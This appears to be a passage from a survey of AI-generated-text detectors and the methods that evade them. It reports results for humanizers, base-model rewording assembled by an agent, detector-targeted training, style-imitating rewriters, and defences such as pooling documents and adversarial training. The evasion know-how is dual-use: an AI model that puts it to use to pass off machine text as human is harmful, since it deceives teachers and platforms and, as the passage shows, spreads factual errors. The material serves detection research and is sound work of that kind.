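Base models are poor assistants. OLMo-2-32B averaged 0.22 on Dhingra and Pruthi's quality measures when asked directly for stories, health advice or text that follows exact instructions. Claude Opus 5, working as an agent, averaged about 0.89 on the same tasks. A student who wants an essay therefore gets little help from a base model alone.

Dhingra and Pruthi combined the two. The agent planned each answer and assembled most of it from passages written by the base model or from the user's own material, adding its own words in between. The table shows the results when the agent aimed to borrow 90% of the text. Each task has its own quality measure, so quality scores are comparable only within a row.

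| Task | Pangram 4, agent alone | Pangram 4, with base model | Quality, agent alone | Quality, with base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Answers based on a document | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Exact instructions | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Health questions | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The average Pangram score fell from 0.77 to 0.24. The document task contributes little to this drop, since the agent copied much of its answer from the human-written document either way. The score stayed high on health questions, probably because the agent couldn't find enough usable text and wrote more of the answer itself.

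Asking the agent to avoid the habits of AI prose didn't work, and the average score rose slightly to 0.82. In a smaller test, letting the agent check drafts against Pangram up to 15 times per text lowered the average only to 0.75. With only a few attempts, even a capable agent evidently can't find the changes that rewriting models learn through reinforcement learning.

The method raised the cost of a story at list prices from $0.06 to about $1.70, and of a health answer from $0.13 to $3.60, before the cost of running the base model. Dhingra and Pruthi also found that some stories wandered off the subject, which the automatic quality scores may not fully reflect. Still, the study shows that a text can combine the planning of a strong assistant with the wording of a base model, and the detector responds mostly to the wording.

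### Humanizers and the companies' own tests

Most people who want to disguise AI text use a commercial humanizer. The obvious defence is to train the detector on humanized text. Masrour, Emi and Spero, who work on Pangram's detector, tried this in *DAMAGE* (2025), and *One-Pager Brief on Pangram Labs* reproduces a table of results:

| Detector | AI text caught | Humanized AI text caught |
|---|---|---|
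| Binoculars | 94% | 30% |
| GPTZero | 96% | 35% |
| Pangram before training on humanized text | 100% | 73% |
| Pangram after training on humanized text | 100% | 94% |

The additional training cut Pangram's miss rate from 27% to 6%. GPTZero, a trained detector, did about as badly as Binoculars, which is not trained for detection, so being trained helped little by itself.

GPTZero now also trains on AI text disguised by paraphrasing prompts, repeated translation, open paraphrasing models and commercial humanizers. Its developers also attack their own detector, using its gradients to find the most important words and replacing them without raising perplexity much. In their test of 1,000 disguised texts, GPTZero caught 93.5%, Originality 57.3% and Pangram 49.7%.

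In Pangram's test, GPTZero missed about two thirds of the humanized texts, and in GPTZero's test, Pangram missed half. Each detector caught more than 93% in its own company's test. The difference is probably partly due to timing, since the tests were about a year apart and used different versions. But GPTZero had also been trained on output from the same nine humanizing services used in its test, so that test mainly measures performance on tools covered in its training.

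The need to keep false positives low also limits how far this training can go. Pangram says several of its internal models detect humanized text almost perfectly, but it doesn't release them because they wrongly flag more human writing. That is sensible for a product people use to accuse students, but it means Pangram knowingly accepts missing some humanized text that it could detect.

### Independent tests that disagree

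Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared how much AI text commercial detectors catch under "policy caps", which are limits a school or company sets on the share of human texts flagged as AI. Only Pangram met a 0.5% cap without losing much of its ability to detect AI text. It was also largely robust to a humanizer, while GPTZero missed around half or more of the humanized texts.

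A year later, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues got a very different result for Pangram in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. They collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, about half from 2013–2015 and the rest from 2023–2025. They had Gemini 3 Flash produce three new versions of each, then ran them all through the humanizer Undetectable AI version 11. For the 2023–2025 papers, the table gives the share of AI-labelled texts that each detector missed.

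| Text | Pangram 3.2 | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| AI edited the abstract | 20% | 52% |
| AI edited the abstract with the full article available | 18% | 49% |
| AI wrote a new abstract from the article | 3% | 15% |
| All three kinds after humanizing | 97% | 96% |

The labels make detection look somewhat worse than it was. Two thirds of the "AI" texts were human abstracts that a language model had edited, and it's debatable whether a detector should label them AI. But this can't explain the low detection rate in the last row. The detectors caught under 4% of the humanized texts, so even if every text they caught was fully AI-written, they missed at least 88% of the fully AI-written ones. A different cut-off wouldn't have fixed Pangram's results either, because its average score after humanizing was 0.03 to 0.04, far below the cut-off of 0.5.

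The choice of humanizer is a more likely cause. In its report, GPTZero rates only Undetectable, of the nine services, as highly able to get past simple detectors. GPTZero also reported that all nine were ineffective against its own detector, but six months later Undetectable's version 11 got at least 96% of AI-labelled abstracts past it. Undetectable's developers may have improved it in the meantime, or abstracts may be easier to disguise than the mixture of genres in GPTZero's test. Karr and colleagues used one humanizer at one combination of settings, so their result doesn't show how often detection fails this badly.

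The humanizer's simpler vocabulary is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Long words fell from 18% to 14% of tokens, and words from a standard academic list fell from 16% to 12%. But before humanizing, these shares correlated only weakly with the detectors' scores (about 0.3). The humanizer also made the average text about 50 words longer.

Using a second detector wouldn't have helped much. The rank correlation between the two detectors' scores fell from 0.74 before humanizing to 0.19 afterwards. So if both detectors label a humanized text as human, that is little reassurance that a person wrote it, and if one labels it as AI, the other is unlikely to agree.

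In the same experiment, Pangram flagged 80% of the recent abstracts that AI had only edited, and GPTZero flagged 48%. A researcher who has AI tidy a human-written abstract is therefore much more likely to be flagged than one who has AI write the abstract and then humanizes it. GPTZero's "polished" category is meant to distinguish AI-edited human writing from text written entirely by AI, and in the company's own test it correctly labelled 90% of 4,631 polished texts. The category helps only if the school checks it as well as the overall AI score.

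### How long a result lasts

GPTZero's *AI Detection* says researchers often treat detectors as if they never changed and don't report which version they tested. This criticism is fair, since Pangram had already replaced version 3.2 twice by the time Karr and colleagues published their results for it. Pangram (2026) released version 3.3 in May and says it catches twice as many commercially humanized texts as its predecessor. If that held for these abstracts, version 3.3 would still catch only about 7% of them.

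The company makes a much stronger claim for Pangram 4, saying it catches 98.83% of texts across 13 common humanizers (The Decoder, 2026). Repeating the experiment on abstracts with Pangram 4 and the same version of Undetectable would show how much of that improvement holds against a tool that beat the previous detector.

Comparisons also depend on how researchers count a mixed verdict. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested three detectors on passages that were entirely human or entirely AI, and counted "mixed" as a miss when the passage was AI. In its report, GPTZero instead adds up a competitor's probabilities for every class except human when calculating AUROC. A detector that often labels AI passages "mixed" would therefore score worse under Epoch AI's method than under GPTZero's.

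### What rewriting does to the content

Xu and colleagues built a humanizer on the idea that text from base models already looks human to detectors. They lightly trained a model to turn AI paraphrases back into the human originals, then had it rewrite each AI text ten times. With each round, the texts on average scored as more human on both detectors and kept less of their original meaning.

Changing only the model's final layer, which converts its internal state into a score for each token, didn't reproduce the result. With Llama, the detectors' scores improved, but the text lost its meaning much faster. With Qwen, the text still looked mostly machine-written. Changing the token probabilities directly affects perplexity, but it wasn't enough to get past these trained detectors while preserving the meaning.

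In one printed example, the source text says that police apologised for a sandcastle "crime scene" on a beach. After ten rewrites, the text says that someone filmed the officers, that the police force is "appalled", and that an earlier incident happened in November 2018 instead of 2016. Both detectors gave this version a human score of 100%. GPT-5-nano, which judged how well each rewrite preserved the meaning, gave it 9 out of 10.

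Dhingra and Pruthi used a stricter test to measure how much rewriting damages factual accuracy. They had Claude Opus 5 answer questions using a supplied document, then checked whether the document supported every claim. A single unsupported sentence failed the whole answer. The answers scored 0.82 for factuality before rewriting, 0.03 after five rounds with the humanizer from Xu and colleagues, and 0.01 after ten. DIPPER, an older paraphrasing model, reduced the score to 0.02 in a single pass. At these rates, a reader checking rewritten reports against their sources would find an error in almost every one.

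Such errors seem to be a side effect of rewriting, not the reason it evades detection, as Wang, Zhu and Chen's tests of commercial humanizers also suggested. The errors can still help reveal that a text is AI-written, because a teacher or editor who finds a wrong date or an invented quotation can ask the writer about it, even when the detector scores the text as human.

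## Writing style and judging several documents together

Another approach, besides likelihood detectors and trained detectors, comes from authorship attribution, which tries to identify the author of an anonymous text. It treats a language model as an author with its own writing habits. Rivera Soto and colleagues retested Nicks and colleagues' training procedure against a detector of this kind and found that models trained this way kept their habits. They then built a rewriter that disguises the habits too, and detection recovered only when a detector could judge several documents together.

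### How a style embedding learns from human authors

A style embedding turns a text into a vector, placed so that texts by the same author lie close together whatever their topic. *Learning Universal Authorship Representations* (Rivera-Soto, Miano and colleagues, 2021) introduced the embedding behind most of this work. Training needs only a large collection of writing with usernames attached, so nobody has to label texts as formal or chatty. The model reads two samples at a time, and training moves their vectors together if the same person wrote both and apart otherwise. Closeness is again the cosine of the angle between two vectors.

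Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues (2024) trained the embedding in *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text using Style Representations* on Reddit comments by five million people. Each matching pair came from different points in one person's history, because people's subjects change more over the months than their punctuation does.

The embedding may still learn topics, since someone who posts about football today will probably do so next year. Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* by hiding every noun, main verb, adjective and adverb in the training data, nearly half of all tokens. The resulting embeddings were only slightly worse at finding texts by the same author, and sometimes better. The embeddings still capture some information about topic. Wang and colleagues also argue that style shows only over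 a fair amount of text, since a characteristic misspelling may not appear in any given sentence.

A newer method doesn't need usernames. In *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026) trained a language model to restore human texts from machine paraphrases. The model also received a vector for the original's meaning, which stayed fixed during training, and a second vector that was learned. Because the paraphrase and the fixed vector already supplied the meaning, the second vector mostly captured what the paraphrase had changed, which is a workable definition of style.

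### Training a model against StyleDetect

StyleDetect, the detector from the 2024 study, needs examples of text known to be machine-written; the main experiments used 100. It embeds these examples and scores a new text by its cosine similarity to them. The standard embedding was trained only on human writing, so a new language model doesn't make it obsolete, although someone still has to collect the examples.

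When Rivera Soto and colleagues trained a generator against Fast-DetectGPT, that detector's AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.35, while StyleDetect's went from 0.97 to 0.96. Training against StyleDetect itself also left it at 0.96. The first version of the paper, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), *Language Models Optimized to Fool Detectors Still Have a Distinct Style*, gives fuller figures for one generator, Mistral-7B, with StyleDetect using a single machine example:

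| AUROC | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | StyleDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Mistral-7B | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Trained against Fast-DetectGPT | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| Trained against StyleDetect | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

In both versions, training against Fast-DetectGPT pushed its AUROC below 0.5, the level of chance, so reversing its scores makes it useful again. Reversal turns 0.35 into 0.65, the starting value, and 0.18 into 0.82, above the original 0.72. StyleDetect needs no reversal, so it still works for a user who doesn't know that anyone has tampered with the generator.

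The samples show that some signs of AI writing survived the training. Asked to reply to a comment about *Game of Thrones*, the trained Mistral-7B dropped the chatty opening of the original model's reply and used less predictable words. But it ended with "A testament to George R.R. Martin's captivating narrative", which few Reddit users would write.

The reason training against StyleDetect achieved nothing is less clear. The KL penalty was fairly weak (β = 0.1), so it probably wasn't what kept the model's style from changing. Rivera Soto and colleagues point to the variety of human writing: if one person writes only in capitals and another only in lower case, a model can't move towards both. But StyleDetect measures only how close a text is to the machine examples, so a model could evade it by consistently adopting any one unusual style. The limits of preference training may explain more.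 The training pairs are texts the model already writes, and if both texts in a pair have much the same style, preferring one teaches the model little about writing differently.

### What the machine examples contribute

StyleDetect has an advantage over the other detectors because it is given 100 machine texts of the kind it will have to judge, while Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars are given none. Rivera Soto and colleagues acknowledge this, so they included a control called SemDetect, which makes the same kind of comparison with a semantic embedding, one that places texts close together when they mean similar things. If the examples alone explained StyleDetect's results, the choice of embedding shouldn't matter much.

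Tests by the same group in 2024 and 2026 show that examples help mainly when the detector compares style. The tests use AUROC(1), which covers only the cut-offs that wrongly flag at most 1% of human texts, rescaled so that 0.5 is still guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.75 means that the detector catches about half of the machine texts, averaged over those cut-offs. In 2024, with documents in groups of ten, Rivera Soto and colleagues got 0.96 from the style embedding and 0.72 from a semantic one. In the 2026 tests, with five examples, an embedding trained on paraphrases scored 0.96, the best earlier style embedding 0.89 and the semantic embedding 0.62. With one example, the paraphrase-trained embedding scored 0.69, the same as Binoculars with none.

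The examples don't have to come from the generator being tested. Rivera Soto and colleagues tried every pairing of example source and target using Reddit comments by three newer models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Mistral-Nemo. The largest loss was on Mistral-Nemo, where AUROC(1) fell from 0.81 with its own examples to 0.75 with Qwen3-8B's. This suggests that current chat assistants share much of their style. The result is little evidence about base models, whose wording GPTZero and Pangram also tend to classify as human.

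Some kinds of editing also disguise the style. In the 2024 study, detection got worse as the paraphrasing model DIPPER rewrote more of the machine texts. Adding paraphrased machine texts to the detector's examples recovered much of the loss, but this depends on the detector's owner being able to guess how people are disguising their text.

### Imitating a particular author

One way to try to evade a detector that relies on style is to imitate another writer. TinyStyler, a small model that rewrites text to match samples of an author's work, cut StyleDetect's AUROC from 0.98 to 0.87 but raised that of Binoculars from 0.79 to 0.92. The rewrites were closer to human style but, judging by Binoculars, more machine-like in their token probabilities, so running both detectors would have worked about as well as before.

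Imitating an author can also push token probabilities the other way. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, further trained three base models on the books of seven authors, including Jane Austen and Charles Dickens, and had them continue real passages. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.33, 0.18 and 0.09 on the three models, so it usually rated the real author's text as more machine-like. The direction seems to depend on the method of imitation. When large chat models imitated bloggers from a few sample posts, the same detector's AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.99.

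Simply asking a chat assistant to imitate a writer only sometimes gets its text past commercial detectors. Epoch AI gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five passages by each of 99 authors and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of the imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality 18%, compared with at most 1% of texts from basic prompts. The detectors missed 1% to 5% of the fiction but 24% to 29% of the scientific writing, and Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific passages. *Who Can You Hide Behind?* (Ameen, Rafat and Islam, 2026) reports a much larger effect on QuillBot's detector, but its rewrites were about four times as long as the originals and sometimes copied from the author's sample.

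Rivera Soto and colleagues tried to defeat both kinds of evidence at once. They trained a version of Mistral-7B to turn machine paraphrases of Reddit comments back into the originals, using other comments by the same person as a guide to style. They then trained it further against a detector built to recognise the model's output. Without this second stage, the rewrites were easier to detect. To disguise a machine text, the system rewrites it in the style of a randomly chosen person, using 16 samples of that person's writing.

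It brought all nine detectors in the test close to chance on single documents, whether they were Reddit comments, Amazon reviews or blog posts. The nine included three versions of StyleDetect with different embeddings and two trained detectors, but no commercial detectors.

The rewrites look convincingly careless. One product review praises a blender that "makes smoothies to a perfect consistancy" and is "soo much quieter" than the old one. The rewrites' average similarity in meaning to the source text was 0.85, above TinyStyler's 0.78 but below the 0.93 of plain paraphrases. Even with scores like these, the meaning can change. One machine comment recommends matching a room's lighting to the screen for "reducing eye strain". The rewrite calls the same lighting "key to consistency of color recog and eye strain", which, read literally, means the lighting helps cause eye strain.

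### How averaging sharpens a small difference

A rewriter that evades a detector on one comment may still leave a slight tendency that shows up across many comments. To look for it, Rivera Soto and colleagues averaged each detector's scores over N documents.

Suppose a detector's scores average 0.50 for human texts and 0.52 for machine texts, and the standard deviation is 0.10 in both groups. The gap is a fifth of a standard deviation, so a single text says almost nothing about its origin. If the N scores are independent, the average of them has a standard deviation of 0.10/√N, while the gap stays at 0.02. With roughly normal scores, this gives:

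AUROC = Φ( 0.02 / (√2 · 0.10/√N) ) = Φ( 0.14 · √N )

| Documents averaged | Standard deviation of the average | AUROC | Machine sources caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.56 | 2% |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.62 | 3% |
| 25 | 0.020 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 400 | 0.005 | 0.998 | 95% |

With 100 documents, the AUROC is 0.92, but a cut-off that wrongly flags 1% of human sources still misses nearly two thirds of machine sources. Halving the gap would quadruple the number of documents needed, in line with the formula from Chakraborty and colleagues.

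Averaging more documents, like lengthening a text, doesn't help once a generator has exactly matched the detector's average score.

### Results with several documents

Rivera Soto and colleagues needed to pool only about five documents to detect text from the model trained against Fast-DetectGPT, because StyleDetect was already good at recognising that model's text from a single document. Even 50 Reddit comments weren't enough to detect the style-imitating rewriter reliably, but about five blog posts were.

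Length explains only part of this difference. The machine texts averaged 58 tokens on Reddit and 104 on blogs, so 50 comments contain about 2,900 tokens and five blog posts only about 520. The more likely reason, which Rivera Soto and colleagues also give, is that the rewriter was trained on Reddit and produces an informal style that stands out in blog posts.

A second run on blog posts by newer generators shows how quickly the evidence builds up. The last column converts AUROC(1) into the average share of rewritten groups the detector caught at its strict cut-offs.

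| Posts pooled | AUROC(1), unmodified | AUROC(1), rewritten | Rewritten groups caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 18% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 74% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 95% |
| 25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

With ten documents, the figure for rewritten text was only 0.68 on Reddit and 0.62 on Amazon reviews. Each of these values comes from the detector that did best at that number of documents. This is a sensible way to measure how vulnerable an evader is to detection, but a school has to choose its detector in advance and may choose a worse one.

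A single long document can supply several samples. In a test on 250 student essays, Rivera Soto and colleagues pooled one to five paragraphs. When the rewriter processed each essay in a single pass, AUROC(1) was 0.79 for one paragraph and 1.00 for three. When it rewrote the essay one paragraph at a time, which kept each piece close to the length the rewriter was trained on, AUROC(1) was 0.53 for one paragraph, 0.67 for three and 0.74 for five. With five paragraphs, the best detector would catch about half of the rewritten essays at strict cut-offs, so a single essay gives a teacher only limited evidence.

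### One author is not a random sample of people

The pooled results probably overstate the detectors' performance in one respect. The Reddit test set holds 12,000 comments by 12,000 people, so a pool of 50 human comments appears to mix 50 writers, and averaging cancels out their quirks. In real use, all 50 documents would come from one person, so that person's quirks would remain in the average.

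Suppose the standard deviation of 0.10 for human texts in the invented example combines lasting differences between people (0.06) with variation between one person's documents (0.08), since 0.06² + 0.08² = 0.10². Averaging shrinks only the variation between documents. With 100 documents by one person, the human average has a standard deviation of about 0.06 instead of 0.01, and the AUROC is 0.63 instead of 0.92. More documents would barely raise the AUROC.

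False accusations would be a worse problem. A cut-off of about 0.523 flags 1% of the mixed pools. Applied to 100 documents from each writer, it would flag about 35% of human writers, those whose ordinary style leans slightly towards the machine's. If cautious, formal prose resembles an assistant's, these would be much the same people whom perplexity detectors wrongly flag.

A developer can avoid the excess accusations by setting the cut-off on pools of documents that each come from one person, though that doesn't restore the lost accuracy. The 2024 study did group documents by individual author, and its score of 0.96 with ten documents shows that pooling works for individual writers when nobody has disguised the machine text. The study also embedded the ten documents together instead of averaging ten separate scores, so habits that appear only across several documents could affect the score.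 Nobody has yet run this test on text from the style-imitating rewriter.

### Who holds several documents

Rivera Soto and colleagues address the objection that an evader can collect any number of samples to imitate, while a detector has only what the evader chooses to submit. They reply that many institutions already hold the documents needed for detection. Schools keep students' earlier essays and discussion posts, conference organisers can pool the reviews that one reviewer submits, and platforms such as Reddit and Amazon store whole posting histories. They conclude that decisions about AI use should rest on several samples from a source, especially in universities, where a false accusation can seriously harm a student.

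Judging several documents together suits platforms best, because a platform can remove an account without deciding which of its reviews a machine wrote. A student may hand in only a handful of essays a year, on different subjects and in different genres. Earlier essays could show how the student normally writes, but the student has them too and could give them to a rewriter as the style to imitate. In the experiments, the style imitated was always a random stranger's, so it is unclear how well comparing an essay with the student's own work would work in that case.

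Averaging also assumes that one source wrote everything in the pool. Suppose a student writes eight essays and has a chatbot write two. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.97 on single essays, averaging all ten scores separates this student from one who wrote all ten with an AUROC of only about 0.88, assuming normal and independent scores. The student's own eight essays shrink the gap in average score to a fifth of what it would be if the chatbot had written all ten. With a weak detector, the school would therefore need 25 times as many essays to separate the two students equally well.

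StyleDetect's examples raise a similar problem. In its main tests, the 2024 study assumes that each set of examples comes entirely from one model. A teacher who builds a set from student essays suspected of being AI-written may include some that a student wrote or heavily edited, and later comparisons would then count part of that student's style as a sign of AI.

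## What the cases share and how to choose features that are hard to match

In all six cases, machine text scored as human on some measure or overshot the human value, but other evidence of its origin remained. That evidence varied greatly between cases, as did the drawbacks of evading detection.

| Case | Statistic | What changed the text | Matched or overshot | What still detected it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
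| Decoding settings | Perplexity, word frequencies | One sampling setting | Eta sampling nearly matched, repetition penalty overshot | A classifier trained on many settings | Small near human values, nonsense far beyond them |
| Log-probability training | Average log-probability | Preference training | Overshot | RoBERTa-large | Slightly worse prediction of human text |
| Rewriting models | Scores of one or two detectors | Reinforcement learning | Often overshot | MAGE, at lenient cut-offs | Lost or altered content |
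| Marker words | Frequency of words like *delve* | Authors' edits, newer models | Fell part of the way back | Less well-known words, counted across a corpus | Almost none |
| Commercial detectors | A trained detector's score | Base models, humanizers | Mostly scored as human | Newer versions, in part | Weak answers from base models, factual errors from rewriting |
| Writing style | Style and likelihood scores | Rewriting in a stranger's style | Nearly matched on one document | Several documents together | Some changed meanings |

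Deliberate attempts to score as human overshot more often than accidental changes did. Holtzman and colleagues designed nucleus sampling to produce good prose, base models learn to predict human text, and newer chat models seem to have dropped *delve* as a side effect of retraining. All of these moved the text's statistics towards those of human writing, and nothing pushed them further. A reward for scoring as human, however, can keep rising after the text passes the human average. The repetition penalty is an exception, because engineers introduced it for quality and it still overshot, even at the mildest setting tested.

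The detector that the evader targeted usually lost the most accuracy, and held-out detectors lost accuracy mainly when they measured something similar. Base models are an exception, since they got past commercial detectors without targeting any. The amount of text also mattered in the marker-word and style-rewriter cases, where the evidence was too weak to judge one text but strong enough to judge a corpus or, in some genres, a handful of posts.

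### What it costs to match a feature

A feature is useful against an evader if matching it costs more than evasion is worth. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, make this precise with a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule f that gives every input a value of +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant sees the rule and can change an input x into y at a cost c(x, y), so Contestant picks the y that maximises

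f(y) − c(x, y)

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so Contestant changes a rejected input only if turning it into an accepted one costs less than 2. Jury knows this and tries to classify people by their original inputs.

Hardt and colleagues illustrate the problem with school admissions. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, but if schools selected on it, parents could buy books and leave them unread. Perplexity is similar because changing the generator's settings can raise the perplexity of text that no human wrote.

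Suppose a detector measures two features, surprisal and consistency (how well later paragraphs fit earlier ones). A machine draft scores 0 on both, and a typical human text scores 3 on both. Raising surprisal by one point takes 0.1 units of effort, while raising consistency by one point takes 1 unit because it requires careful rewriting. These numbers are invented.

| Rule for accepting a text as human | Cheapest way to pass | Cost | Worth it? |
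|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal of at least 2.5 | Raise surprisal by 2.5 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Surprisal + consistency of at least 5 | Raise surprisal by 5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.1 × surprisal + consistency of at least 2.5 | Any combination that reaches 2.5 | 2.5 | No |
| At least 2.5 on each | Raise both by 2.5 | 2.75 | No |

Including the hard-to-change feature in the second row's sum barely helps, because the evader can compensate with more of the easy one. Adding features to a detector therefore doesn't necessarily make it harder to beat. The third row weights each feature by its cost, meaning how hard it is to change. Hardt and colleagues prove that when costs are linear, as they are here, Jury loses nothing by using such a rule and only has to find the right threshold.

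Their linear costs let Contestant lower a feature for free, which suits books better than writing. A text can have too much surprisal as well as too little. According to *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026), researchers usually model the cost as the Mahalanobis distance, which counts movement in both directions and allows for features that normally vary together. For two features with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ, the distance for changes of a and b is

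d = √[ (a² + b² − 2ρab) / (1 − ρ²) ]

If surprisal and the use of rare words have a correlation of 0.8, raising both by 1 gives a distance of 1.05, while raising surprisal alone gives 1.67. Similarly, raising the temperature easily increases both together but can't increase surprisal alone. The distance is only a proxy for the loss of text quality, which is the real drawback, since changing the temperature takes no effort however far it moves the text.

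A more serious problem with applying the theory to detectors is that it relies on deserving people raising their scores too. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives an example in which everyone with a score of at least 50 deserves acceptance. If people can raise their scores by 2 points, moving the threshold to 52 restores perfect accuracy, but only because deserving people with scores of 50 or 51 also raise theirs. A student who wrote an essay unaided has no reason to make it look more human, so a stricter cut-off produces more false accusations.

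Adjusting can also be harder for some groups than for others, as in the model in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018). A fluent writer can easily vary vocabulary. For the English learners in the TOEFL experiment, the effective remedy was to have ChatGPT enrich their essays, so the detectors in effect gave honest learners a reason to use AI.

### Criteria for a feature

The theory and the cases suggest choosing features with five properties. A feature should take many separate adjustments to match, and matching it should damage the text or another feature. The generator's owner should be unable to query it. Its signal should get stronger with more text, and it should not single out particular groups of human writers.

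A generator needs few adjustments to match simple averages, because one setting can match several of them. With typical sampling set to 0.3, Dubois and colleagues produced text within 5% of the human values for perplexity, the Zipf exponent, the share of words used only once, the rate at which new words appear, and the chance that two randomly chosen words are the same. The Binoculars detector still identified most of this text as AI-written.

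Measuring how surprisal fluctuates within a text is more robust than averaging it, but broad sampling can defeat both measures. *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection* (2026) found that fluctuation measures lost accuracy more slowly than log-likelihood as sampling became broader. At temperatures above 1.2, however, surprisal could fluctuate more in machine text than in human text, which reversed the score.

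Counting adjustments is also misleading if training has already made them. A base model matches thousands of word frequencies because its developers trained it on human text, so its user doesn't need to adjust them. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) found that the most accurate detectors, Pangram (98%) and GPTZero (91%), also showed the clearest gap between base-model text and text from the same models after further training. High accuracy on chat assistants' output may therefore come largely from features that a base model already matches.

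Crothers, Japkowicz and Viktor (2022) suggested in *Machine Generated Text* that hand-chosen linguistic features might be harder to attack than a neural network. The results from Pedrotti and colleagues support this weakly, since their linear classifier held up better than RoBERTa on Llama's news after Llama was trained on random pairs. But that training didn't target either detector, so the results are little evidence of how either would hold up against a determined attack.

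The best example of a feature that is hard to change without damaging the text comes from spam filtering, and Hardt and colleagues describe it. A spammer can remove the link to malware from a message, but the message is then useless. Surprisal has no such connection to a text's purpose, and generators have matched it easily. Matching style took more computing time. Rivera Soto and colleagues report that their rewriter took 5.6 seconds per text on one data-centre graphics card, about ten times as long as a generator trained to evade Fast-DetectGPT. They argue that this would slow down large-scale use, but it would hardly deter a student, since even at $5 an hour for the card, one rewrite costs less than a cent.

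Two features can be hard to match together if matching one makes the other less like human text. TinyStyler's rewrites, for example, were harder to detect by style but easier to detect with Binoculars. This difficulty lasted until Rivera Soto and colleagues trained a rewriter to evade both kinds of detection.

Keeping a detector secret helps less than one might expect. Hardt and colleagues warn that details leak and that outsiders can often learn a rule from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models this by having Contestant estimate the unpublished rule from examples. An evader may not need examples, because a similar public detector can stand in for the secret one. Nicks and colleagues weakened Originality this way. Obscurity worked somewhat better for marker words, since some of the less publicised ones kept spreading.

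More text helps a detector only if the generated text still differs from human text in some way. Longer texts barely helped RoBERTa-large against the generator trained to evade it, whereas about five blog posts were enough to detect the style rewriter's output.

Judging by the TOEFL essays and patent claims, perplexity fails the last criterion. Style may fail it too if a detector pools one person's documents, because pooling preserves that person's habits. A developer can check for such failures only by measuring false positives separately for each group.

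### Training a detector against a rewriter

Several of the earlier experiments used RADAR as a test. This detector is trained against a model that learns to evade it. *RADAR* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2023) starts with 160,000 human web documents and machine continuations of their openings. A paraphrasing model rewrites the continuations and gets a higher reward when the detector rates a rewrite as more likely to be human. The detector then trains on the human texts, the original machine texts and the rewrites. The two models take turns until neither improves.

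The table gives AUROC averaged over eight generators and four sets of texts. GPT-3.5 played no part in the training.

| Detector | Unmodified machine text | Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | Rewritten by RADAR's paraphraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa classifier | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Log-probability | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| DetectGPT | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

RADAR is a little less accurate on unmodified text, but its accuracy doesn't drop when an unfamiliar paraphraser rewrites the text. The comparison somewhat exaggerates this advantage. Hu and colleagues describe the low scores in the last column as a severe loss of performance, but reversing DetectGPT's predictions turns its score of 0.16 into 0.84, close to its original value. The paraphraser had changed the AI text so much that DetectGPT usually rated it as more human than the human text.

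RADAR's results also suggest that trained detectors may be able to detect text from base models. On text from LLaMA, a version trained on Vicuna, a chat model built from LLaMA, reached 95% of the AUROC of a version trained on LLaMA itself. In the opposite direction, the figure was 68%. However, these models date from 2023 and wrote only short continuations.

The main objection to adversarial training is that an evader can keep training after the detector's developer stops. DEPO's developers trained a rewriter against the finished RADAR detector, and nearly all of its texts got past RADAR. Pangram's training on humanized text in *DAMAGE* had the same limitation, since a different humanizer evaded a later version of Pangram's detector. Adversarial training works against the evasion tools included in it and some that resemble them.

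RADAR's fairness is also unsettled. Its AUROC on the TOEFL essays was 0.82, so it could usually tell learners' essays from machine text. But that score doesn't measure whether a cut-off chosen on native speakers' writing would wrongly flag learners more often than native speakers.

### Perplexity after shuffling

Language models produce sentences that follow closely from the ones before, so shuffling the sentences may disrupt machine text more than human text. *Luminol-AIDetect* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) builds a detector on this idea. The detector measures a text's perplexity with a small model, shuffles the sentences within each paragraph, and measures the perplexity again. If a text has only one sentence, the detector shuffles the words instead.

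The detector computes five features from the two perplexities: their sum, difference, ratio, log ratio and percentage change. It checks whether each value is more typical of human or machine texts in the same genre, then classifies the text by majority vote.

Across eight genres of the RAID benchmark, Luminol-AIDetect wrongly flagged 0.1% of human texts and missed 3.1% of machine texts, compared with 0.5% and 1.7% for Binoculars. Its main advantage was against superficial changes to the text, such as replacing letters with identical-looking characters. Luminol-AIDetect missed 0.6% of the texts altered this way, and Binoculars missed 97.9%.

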